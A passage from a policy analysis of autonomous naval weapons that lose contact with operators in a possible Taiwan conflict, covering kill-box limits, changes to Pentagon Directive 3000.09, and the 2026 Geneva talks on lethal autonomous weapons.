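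Their biggest concession is about a blockade, which they consider China's most likely strategy. They doubt that a US president would use fully autonomous weapons in one, because a single mistake could start a war and the weapons offer no clear advantage over crewed or remotely controlled ones. Merchant ships would also still be trying to reach Taiwan, and the US would be intervening in large part to protect them.

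Even in an invasion, "necessary" is too strong a word for autonomous weapons. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell treat communications as either available or impossible, but a weak link may still carry short messages. If contact did fail completely, a fast missile could still attack a ship that a person had chosen. Their case is stronger for cheap, slow drones, which Taiwan could buy in much larger numbers than missiles.

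They also expect merchant ships to leave as tensions rise, so that most of the vessels still around Taiwan would be involved in the fighting. Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea*, similarly writes that attackers at sea need only take reasonable precautions, because naval war is less likely to harm civilians.

The conflict around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 suggests that some ships would stay. One Sunday in July, amid renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, six vessels crossed and most of the tankers switched off their transponders, according to MarineLink's *Hormuz Traffic Falls to Five-Week Low as Tensions Escalate* (2026). In early September, about ten commodity ships a day were still crossing on average, according to The Straits Times' *Hormuz traffic dips to lowest since May* (2026).

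Other ships couldn't leave, and a public warning doesn't help a crew that has no safe way out. The DeepDraft's *Hormuz Mine-Clearance Claim Meets Seven-Vessel Traffic* (2026) reported in late August that 400 ships and 6,000 seafarers were still trapped, even though the US military said the routes were free of mines.

Critics often object that autonomous weapons can't reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that these critics define the weapons too broadly and misunderstand the legal rule. The reply has some merit, because a weapon that can't tell a ferry from a warship may be safe enough in an area without ferries. But someone has to make sure the area stays free of ferries for as long as the weapon is active.

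### Limits by area, time and target class

People who can't supervise a weapon can still restrict where, when and what it attacks. Several proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons rely on the same limits.

| Limit | What people set before launch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The boundaries within which the weapon may attack | The weapon gets lost, or civilian ships enter |
| Time | When the weapon becomes active and when it must stop | The timer fails, or the fleet arrives late |
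| Target class | The kinds of ship it may attack | The software makes a mistake, or the enemy uses civilian ships or decoys |

An area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately. Suppose the error in a boat's estimated position can grow by 2 km for every hour it travels without GPS. After six hours, the boat could be 12 km from its estimated position. To be sure that it stays inside a kill box 40 km on each side, its operators would have to keep the estimated position at least 12 km from every edge. That leaves a square 16 km on each side, or 16% of the original area. A boat that can recognise a coastline or receive an occasional position fix could use much more of the box.

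The boundary also has to apply to anything the weapon fires, because a boat inside its kill box could launch a torpedo that follows a ship out of it. In the Hellscape plan, drones would lay new mines wherever China clears a path. Crews laying mines under fire may not record every position accurately, which would make the mines harder to remove after the war.

Time limits suit some weapons better than others. An attack drone flying at 185 km/h reaches the far edge of the outer layer, 80 km from shore, in 26 minutes, so its operators can launch it after the fleet appears and let it search only briefly. An underwater drone moving at 3 knots needs more than 14 hours to get there, so it would have to be in place before the fleet arrived and wait, much like a mine.

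A time limit also caps how long weapons could keep attacking after a ceasefire if nobody can recall them. But if the device that disarms them fails once in 100 times, about ten of every 1,000 unused boats would remain live at sea. Giving each boat a second, independent way to disarm itself would reduce this risk at little cost.

Limits on the types of target a weapon may attack are the hardest to rely on around Taiwan. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Roll On Roll Off (RORO) Ferries in Military Operations* warns that China's use of commercial ferries in invasion rehearsals blurs the distinction between military and civilian ships. War on the Rocks raises the possibility of Chinese container ships armed with missiles. China can carry troops past a weapon that spares every ship that looks civilian, but a weapon that attacks ferries may sink one full of passengers.

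A crude rule, such as having a radar seeker ignore weak echoes, may still spare many small fishing boats. A militia boat with large reflectors would lose this protection because its echo would be too strong, while an ordinary trawler beside it might still be safe. But the rule wouldn't protect a neutral freighter, and it might spare a warship designed to have a small echo.

Hammerhead shows why the choice of target class matters. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell describe it as a mine that could identify whether nearby ships are hostile, but the Navy's request, as Scott quotes it, covers submarines. If the Navy extended Hammerhead to surface ships, the mine would have to distinguish warships from merchant ships, a problem that CAPTOR largely avoided.

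### How many civilian ships would a weapon meet?

If r civilian ships normally pass through a kill box each hour, warnings divert a share w of them, and a weapon is active for T hours, the average number it meets is

N = r(1 − w)T

Suppose four civilian ships an hour normally pass and warnings divert 90% of them, leaving 0.4 an hour. A weapon active for six hours meets 2.4 ships on average, and one active for half an hour meets 0.2. If the ships arrive at random, the chance of meeting at least one is 91% in six hours and 18% in half an hour.

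| Situation | Active for 6 hours | Active for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian ships met with no warnings | 24 | 2 |
| Civilian ships met if warnings divert half | 12 | 1 |
| Civilian ships met if warnings divert 90% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Civilian ships mistaken for targets if warnings divert 90% and the seeker rejects 95% of the rest | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. Ships that ignore warnings may also be the hardest to identify, like the tankers that turned off their transponders near Hormuz. If the seeker rejected only half of them, it would mistake 1.2 civilian ships for targets in six hours, ten times as many. China could also send fishing boats into the area despite the warnings.

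The weapons can be active for less time if Taiwan knows more precisely when the fleet will reach them. At 15 knots, a fleet takes about six hours to cross the strait but only 86 minutes to pass through the 40 km outer layer. If Taiwan knows only that the fleet has left port, it may have to keep its weapons active for the whole crossing. If a balloon or radar shows when the fleet enters the outer layer, half an hour may be enough. A single report before launch can therefore shorten the time that civilian ships are at risk, even if the weapons receive no messages after launch.

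### An invasion lane and the open ocean

A kill box is easiest to justify where the enemy has to pass through it. Few of Taiwan's beaches suit a large landing, so defenders can predict roughly where the ships will go. If 50 invasion ships pass through the box during the same six hours, about one in 22 ships there is civilian. If the fleet heads for another beach, every ship the weapon meets may be civilian. Operators should therefore activate the weapons only once they know the fleet is coming, not just because a war has begun.

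A box 30 km wide that spans the outer layer covers 1,200 km². The Philippine Sea is nearly 5,000 times as large. A ship's presence in that sea is very little evidence of what it is doing, so the weapon's software would have to do most of the identification. At the density used in the Tomahawk example, one ship per 100 square nautical miles, a slow drone searching 2,000 square nautical miles an hour would pass 20 ships an hour, or 120 in six hours, and might not pass a single Chinese warship.

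Warnings would also work less well in the open ocean. Merchant ships can avoid the strait by sailing east of Taiwan, but they can't easily avoid the whole Philippine Sea. If they left the strait, many would move into the waters that a drone from Guam would have to cross.

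## The Pentagon's rules for weapons that lose contact

Before US forces could send a drone from Guam to search those waters on its own, the Pentagon would have to approve it under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive is an internal order, not a law. It covers how the armed forces design, buy, test and use such weapons, but it doesn't bind the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a version that leaves out the original's rule about what a drone may do when its link fails.

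### The missing sentence

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels so that, if communications became poor or failed, the weapons could attack only targets that an "authorized human operator" had already selected. A drone that lost its link could stop, return or go on to the target its operator had chosen, but it couldn't search for a new one.

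The rule was only a condition for using the ordinary approval process. The 2012 directive still allowed drones that choose new targets after losing contact, but they also needed approval from three senior officials.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no sentence about lost communications. Its nearest equivalent is a new condition that a semi-autonomous weapon qualifies for ordinary approval only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it still needs senior approval.

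The two versions differ more for a drone that changes target by accident. Its seeker might lose the chosen ship at the same time as the link, then lock on to another ship nearby. In 2012 the makers had a specific duty to prevent this. Under the 2023 text it counts only as a "failure", a term that covers the effects of jamming and poor communications, and the makers have to reduce the risk of wrong attacks "to acceptable levels". Under the definition, this doesn't mean minimising risk by "never engaging targets". A drone that stops whenever it loses contact would avoid most wrong attacks, but the directive doesn't require drones to do this.

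| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous drone loses its link | Must not attack a target that no operator has selected, unless senior officials approve the design | No specific rule |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Meaning of "specific target group" | No definition | Excludes general classes and types |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons meet the standards | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
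| Waiver in an emergency | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy already required a weapon to finish its attack within a time consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it couldn't, it had to end the attack or request an operator's input. The 2023 version added a similar requirement for the geographic area of the attack. Scharre (2023) concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and area.

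A weapon that has lost contact can't get new instructions from an operator, so it has to end the attack when it can no longer stay within its limits. Losing contact doesn't itself end the attack, so a drone that is inside its kill box and has three hours of its allotted time left may keep searching. The directive sets no maximum time or area. A commander could comply whether they intend a drone to search 100,000 km² of the Philippine Sea for 12 hours or a 1,200 km² invasion lane for half an hour.

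### Why did the Pentagon drop it?

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it removed the sentence. Its news article, Garamone (2023), *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, describes the core of the policy as unchanged and gives general reasons for the update, such as advances in technology. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, spoke of clarifying the language.

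Officials did explain some smaller changes. Human Rights Watch reports that, at a briefing for civil society groups, one official said "shall" had become "will" because of the department's style guide. The same official said the drafters had removed a reference to losing "control" because people kept asking how control differed from judgement.

The drafters may have thought that the new wording about autonomous modes made the old sentence unnecessary. Scharre's comment on the paragraph that used to contain the sentence discusses only the new wording, and *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) describes the update as mostly a clarification. This explanation is plausible, but compliance with the old sentence was easier to test. An engineer could cut a drone's link and watch what it attacked, whereas deciding whether a drone has an autonomous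 mode depends partly on what its makers intended.

### When is a group of ships a single target?

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", which the 2023 directive defines as a discrete group, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". The definition excludes a general class of target and a specific type, such as one model of aircraft.

| Order at launch | Status under the 2023 directive | Senior review? |
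|---|---|---|
| Attack any ship in this flotilla, which a patrol aircraft has found | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any destroyer in this box | Autonomous | Yes |
| Attack any ship in this box | Autonomous | Yes |
| A mine in the same box explodes under any ship | The directive doesn't apply | No |

A missile sent at a known flotilla passes the test most easily. For missiles that lock on to a target during flight, the directive also requires crews to use procedures that maximize the chance that the only targets in the seeker's view, when it switches on, are the ones the operator selected. It sets no minimum probability. In the earlier Harpoon example, the chance that the target was alone in view ranged from almost zero to 80%, and all of those launches could comply if the crew had done the best it could with what it knew.

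A flotilla may also break up before the weapon arrives. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks, which scatter while the swarm is on its way. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

Ships would cause the same problem over a much larger area. If a flotilla scatters at 15 knots half an hour before the drones arrive, its ships could be anywhere within about 177 square nautical miles. At the density used earlier, one ship per 100 square nautical miles, that area would contain about two other ships. After two and a half hours, it would grow to about 4,420 square nautical miles and contain about 44 other ships. The drones would still be carrying out the operator's choice if they could recognise the individual ships in the flotilla, but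 they would be attacking a class of target if they could recognise only warships in general.

"Any destroyer in this box" describes a type of target rather than a particular group of ships, even though the box limits where they can be. But if a scout has found three Chinese destroyers in the box and the operator selects those three, the same drone with the same software could count as semi-autonomous. If a fourth destroyer sails in unseen and the drone hits it, the drone has attacked a ship that nobody selected, even if its operators might welcome the result. As with LRASM, whether the drone counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on what people knew at launch.

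The order for the outer layer of the Hellscape plan is in effect "any ship in this box", which is clearly a general class of targets. Taiwan doesn't have to follow US policy for its own weapons, but if the United States sold it such drones, the directive would require the sale to go through the usual export and technology-security checks.

Both versions of the directive exempt mines but don't define them. This could matter for underwater drones that wait on the seabed for a ship to pass, because calling one a mine might spare its makers a senior review. The law of war and the Pentagon's other rules on buying weapons would still apply.

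### Senior review and its waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest-ranking officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

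Before development, the officials check that the design allows human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also require a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests against an enemy's countermeasures. Before fielding, they check the test results, the final legal review, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

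Approval covers a particular use of a weapon. If the weapon's software, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially, it needs a new review. A drone approved for a cleared lane in the Taiwan Strait would probably need another review before it could search for targets in the Philippine Sea. Commanders also need approval to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one, so a captain whose drones are being jammed couldn't let them start choosing targets without it.

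Some autonomous weapons don't need the review, including those that defend ships and bases while an operator supervises. In 2012 this exemption covered on-site weapons defending crewed ships and bases. Scharre explains that people were therefore close enough to shut down a faulty weapon by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. A drone ship could carry a gun that picks its own targets while the supervisor is hundreds of kilometres away.

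That supervisor needs a communications link to stop the gun. If jamming cuts the link while a fishing boat is approaching the drone ship, nobody can intervene, and the directive doesn't specifically require the gun to stop firing. The old sentence wouldn't have applied, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons. But the 2012 directive did require senior approval before anyone could put such a gun on an uncrewed vessel.

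In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. An invasion of Taiwan would qualify. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. The 2012 version didn't allow a waiver of the legal review, but the 2023 version omits that exception. This may make little difference, because another part of the directive still requires the armed services to review the legality of every such weapon. The time and area limits also still apply under a waiver.

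It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used these rules. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. DefenseScoop (2023) asked over several months whether the Pentagon had approved any autonomous weapons, and officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific ones. In July 2026 Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no official statement ruling it out.

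### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), this doesn't mean that a person must approve each attack, though Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often say there is such a requirement.

Neither version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a person to take part in every decision to use lethal force. If either did, there would be little reason to have a special review for weapons that attack without an operator's approval. Even senior officers have misunderstood this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a four-star general who said in 2021 that a person had to take part in any decision to use lethal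 force against another person, and that he thought this was well within existing policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

People can exercise this judgement before launch. A commander would have to understand how a drone recognises ships, find out what traffic is in the kill box, and decide how long the drone may search there. The 2023 version seems to allow this, since reviewers are to look for human judgement in planning as well as use.

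Just Security reports that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable up to a point. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles has only seconds to fire, while a drone launched from Guam flies for hours.

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level of human judgement is appropriate or who decides. It also criticises the 2023 version for deleting several references to "control", a word that covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to use it. The difference between judgement and control is especially important after a link fails, because the commander has already exercised judgement by launching the drone but can no longer stop it.

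Human Rights Watch is right that the directive gives too little guidance on weapons that are out of contact. A commander's information about shipping, like a cue, goes out of date while the weapon is in flight. The directive could limit how old that information may be when the weapon starts searching, or require a fresh report before long searches. It currently leaves such limits to commanders and reviewers.

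### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't mention lost communications. It directs the armed forces to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which could mean faster or fewer reviews. But it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Nobody can do either with a weapon that has lost its link, so an update that followed this definition strictly would restrict such weapons more than the 2023 version does.

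The deadline was 3 September. By early December no new version seemed to be public, so the 2023 text was still the latest available. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished an update without releasing it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has restored the lost-communications rule or loosened the limits on time and area.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions a week after the order and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and warned that the United States could lose the use of an ally's bases after an accident. He did not ask about lost links, but one question was about enemies who might manipulate a weapon into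 hitting the wrong target, which China's militia could attempt with decoys.

NOTUS reported the following week that Gallego had received no reply, and none appears to have become public since. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about the update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he said Congress could codify the human role in decisions to use force.

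The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed something like this. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill from June that would make the senior review a legal requirement. It would also require weapons to allow supervision, let operators intervene in or end an attack, and send them enough data to monitor it. These rules would exclude most weapons designed to work without a link if they applied throughout an attack, but would change much less if they applied only while the link worked. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

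The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that officials want Congress to give it its own buying authority. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate authority he already has. The published details don't cover who would approve the command's weapons. Under the 2023 directive, the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies submit autonomous weapons for senior review. If the new command bought its own drones, the Pentagon would have to give it the same duty or have one of those bodies submit the drones for review.

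## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on its own, and the directive doesn't restrict China. An international agreement could restrict both the United States and China. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing one. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

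The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Most members wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The members settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to American and Israeli opposition as well.

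Even a binding protocol would apply only to countries that accept it, because CCW members can largely choose which protocols to join. Taiwan can't join at all, since the UN doesn't treat it as a state. The protocol therefore wouldn't stop Taiwan from using the Hellscape plan's drones unless the United States made compliance a condition of its arms sales. The CCW has also left out naval weapons before, by excluding anti-ship mines from its protocol on landmines.

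### Could a weapon out of contact comply?

The new talks start from several years of drafting. The negotiating text, dated 18 December 2025, is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which accepted the wording only provisionally. The text doesn't mention jamming, lost communications or the sea, so a lawyer would have to apply its general provisions to a weapon that has lost its link.

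| Provision in the December 2025 text | Could a weapon out of contact at sea comply? |
|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate" human judgement and control | Yes, if people can exercise it before launch |
| Effects that people can anticipate and limit | Probably for half an hour in an invasion lane, but hardly for a long search of the open ocean |
| Limits on types of target | Yes, as far as its seeker can tell ships apart |
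| Limits on duration | Yes, with a timer |
| Limits on area | Yes, if it can work out its position without GPS |
| Limits on the number of attacks | Yes, and a drone that destroys itself can attack only once |
| No significant change to the mission's parameters without a person | Yes, if people decided its lost-link behaviour beforehand |
| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | Not by command, but a timer would do |

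The December text does not require people to supervise a weapon continuously, a duty that would bar any attack after the link fails. Most of its measures are limits that people can set before launch. The wording on deactivation is especially lenient, since it asks states to make sure that people can switch the weapon off "and/or" that it can disable itself. A boat that nobody can contact could therefore comply by sinking itself after six hours, but it would not comply if the text required both.

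The rule on anticipating effects is harder to satisfy, especially in the open ocean, where a commander would know little about the ships a slow drone might meet.

The rule on mission parameters comes closest to covering lost-link behaviour. A crew could program a boat to attack any warship in its kill box if contact ends, and the boat would only be following its instructions. But in DARPA's CODE trials, drones without contact adapted to unexpected targets and reassigned tasks among themselves. Armed versions of these drones might break the rule if they changed the kinds of target they attacked, but taking a new route to the same target would probably be acceptable.

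### What delegates cut in September

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after removing several of these provisions. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a Korean magazine article, compares the report with a June draft. The report no longer bars weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. It also omits the draft's limit on the number of attacks and its requirement that a weapon's behaviour be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

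The article also lists the rule on mission parameters among the cuts. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegation still referred to a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before the group adopted the report. Delegates may therefore have removed or reworded the rule that evening. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours.

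Delegations disagreed over a draft provision on anticipating a weapon's effects, an issue that matters most for weapons on long flights. Israel said the law requires a reasonable estimate of harm based on the information available before an attack, but doesn't require anyone to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States thought the provision duplicated another one. Austria replied that it had long been in the draft without objections and fully reflected existing law.

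If Austria is right, the duty still applies under the law of war despite the cut. But Israel's reading would make it much easier to launch a weapon that then loses contact. A commander could check the shipping at launch and argue that this was enough, even if the weapon started searching 14 hours later.

Delegates also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Hankyoreh 21 says the United States was among those behind the change. Portugal, Pakistan and other countries opposed it because the new word order could allow control by the machine itself.

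In 2025 Pakistan had explained that judgement, in the original phrase, meant deciding whether a target was lawful and whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. Control meant being able to act on that decision, for example by starting, stopping or limiting an attack. By that standard, people who launch a boat into a kill box keep some control after the link fails, because the limits they set still apply.

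### Which weapons would the rules cover?

The final definition covers a system that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with deadly effect without an operator's intervention (analysed in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the purpose of the design doesn't matter. A boat that normally waits for an operator's approval could therefore fall under the definition if it can also attack without that approval.

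In den Bosch also explained an apparent exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". It applies only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out the group themselves, such as a particular formation, rather than giving the weapon only a category and letting it select which objects to attack. The Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction between a known flotilla and any destroyer in a defined area.

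EJIL: Talk! points out another uncertainty. Earlier drafts covered "functionally integrated" combinations of weapons and other components, while the final version covers components "operating together". A scout drone that sends cues to a boat might now count as part of the weapon, even though the boat could attack without it. If negotiators restored the limit on the number of attacks, it would matter whether a raid by 100 one-way drones counted as 100 systems that each attack once or as one system that attacks 100 times.

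### What the main governments want

The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat. Such an agreement would let the United States keep using its own directive to decide which weapons may attack while out of contact with their operators.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted states to choose its forms and methods, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under this approach, a government could decide that limiting where and how long a weapon operates counts as human control.

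At the same meeting, China supported further rules and a mandate that everyone could accept. Its most relevant proposal for lost links came in a 2022 working paper, where it suggested banning "unacceptable" weapons with five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone boat out of contact may well have the first three. But if a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, as China seems to have meant, the ban wouldn't cover the boat as long as it could tell ships apart or didn't keep learning.

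Turkey addressed continuous supervision most directly, saying that references to control shouldn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposes using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants stricter limits on targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature" and names warships as an example. Other objects become targets only through their use. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day, for example, may be back in civilian service when the weapon strikes.

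At sea, the ICRC's rule would protect ordinary ferries, but it would also protect many of the ships in an invasion. A ferry that China had commandeered could be a lawful target because of its use, but the rule would still forbid attacking it with an autonomous weapon. China's landing ships can carry only a small share of an invasion force, so most of the troops would have to travel in ships that autonomous weapons were not allowed to attack, or arrive by air. Taiwan could still attack the ferries with weapons whose operators chose the target, which is easiest close to shore.

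Many other states want a treaty soon. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027, while Peru's ambassador suggested 30 days over two years. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported binding rules, which is just over three-quarters of the CCW's membership if all 98 are members.

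These states don't necessarily want to ban every weapon that can lose contact. Austria told the September meeting that humans must always remain in control, which would rule out such weapons if taken literally. But the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that a day before the final report, Austria had accepted, as a minimum basis for further work, a draft that did not require constant supervision.

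### What Trump and Xi said about human control

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to fight over Taiwan, have also discussed human control directly. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

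China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

The two versions could lead to different rules for a drone that loses its link. If a commander launches the drone into a kill box, a human has been involved in the decision, which might satisfy Bessent's version. But the drone would be much harder to describe as always under human control. Without an agreed text, each government can choose the reading that suits its own weapons. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden met in November 2024, both governments' written accounts of the meeting included the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrow, but each government can quote it to the other.

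### Why inspectors can't simply look at the weapon

Inspectors can count missiles or warships, but they can't tell by looking at a boat whether it needs an operator's permission to attack. A software change could remove that requirement overnight without any visible change to the boat.

A country could let inspectors read its software and record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. At the next visit, they could check that the boats still ran the approved version. The check wouldn't show what the boats had run between visits, or what they would run in a war. Reading the software would also help an enemy design better decoys. Turkey insisted that nothing in the September report should require countries to share source code or training data.

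Records could help investigators after an attack. At the talks, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. An order permitting an attack already needs a code that proves who sent it, so the control station could keep a signed list of approvals. Investigators could then compare that list with the ships that were hit. Italy called traceability an important safeguard against unintended attacks, but delegates cut it, along with other requirements. Even if traceability were required, the records would belong to the country under suspicion, and the explosion would usually destroy the weapon's own record.

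Limits built into hardware are easier to check than limits in software. A boat's warhead could depend on a separate battery that runs out after 12 hours, whatever the software does. If a country left this battery limit out of 50 of its 1,000 boats, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. The country could still fit bigger batteries later, but it would have to open hundreds of boats, whereas one update could remove a software limit from all of them overnight.

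### Smaller agreements

Governments could also agree on narrower measures, with or without a treaty.

| Measure | Could jamming undermine it? | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down when contact ends | Yes, because a jammer would stop every weapon | In a test, until the software changes |
| Attack no new targets after contact ends | Partly, because the weapon can still attack the target a person chose | In a test, until the software changes |
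| Time limit | No, if the weapon has its own clock | Yes, if the limit is in hardware |
| Declared zone | False GPS signals could lead the weapon outside it | Partly, because attacks outside it would be evidence of a breach or a fault |
| Incident channel | Hardly, because it connects governments and not weapons | Each side knows whether the other answers |
| Ban on attacking people | No | Rarely, because the target description is in software |

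Mandatory shutdown would prevent the most mistakes, but it is the measure that a navy expecting jamming is least likely to accept. A short grace period would make it more acceptable. A boat allowed 20 minutes after losing contact could travel 25 km at 75 km/h, enough to cross a 20 km ring of jamming and hit a ship that an operator had chosen, but it couldn't hunt for hours. A slow drone from Guam that lost contact early in its flight would still have to abandon its mission, so the United States might accept such a rule for boats near Taiwan but not for drones that cross the Philippine Sea.

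The 1907 mine rules required a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour of leaving its user's control. The CCW's own landmine protocol also sets time limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Negotiators could set similar limits for autonomous weapons, in hours instead of days.

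A declared zone gives merchant crews a chance to leave, but it also tells the enemy roughly where the weapons are. Governments tend to make such zones large. Britain's exclusion zone around the Falklands in 1982 had a radius of 200 nautical miles and an area of about 431,000 km², nearly 360 times that of a 1,200 km² invasion lane. An agreement would therefore need to limit the zone's size and state that neutral ships inside it don't become targets.

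An incident channel would be most useful in a blockade or a crisis, when both sides still want to avoid a wider war. The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If a drone boat went astray, its owner could admit it had lost contact with the boat and tell the other side where it was heading and when its timer would disable it. This would work only if the other side answered, and in February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

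A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would restrict navies very little. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for one in December, and the working paper proposes banning weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or aimed at a description of a person. A missile that searches for a warship's radar and hull would remain legal, although it would kill the crew. The ban would have more effect on beach fighting, where soldiers nearby could mostly choose the targets themselves. It may therefore be one of the easier rules to agree on, but it would give a freighter's crew almost no protection.

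### Does the fear of jamming make restraint impossible?

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that no country will accept limits on them if its enemy can jam its communications links. The argument is strong against a rule requiring weapons to shut down when they lose contact, because a country that obeyed the rule couldn't check whether its enemy would do the same.

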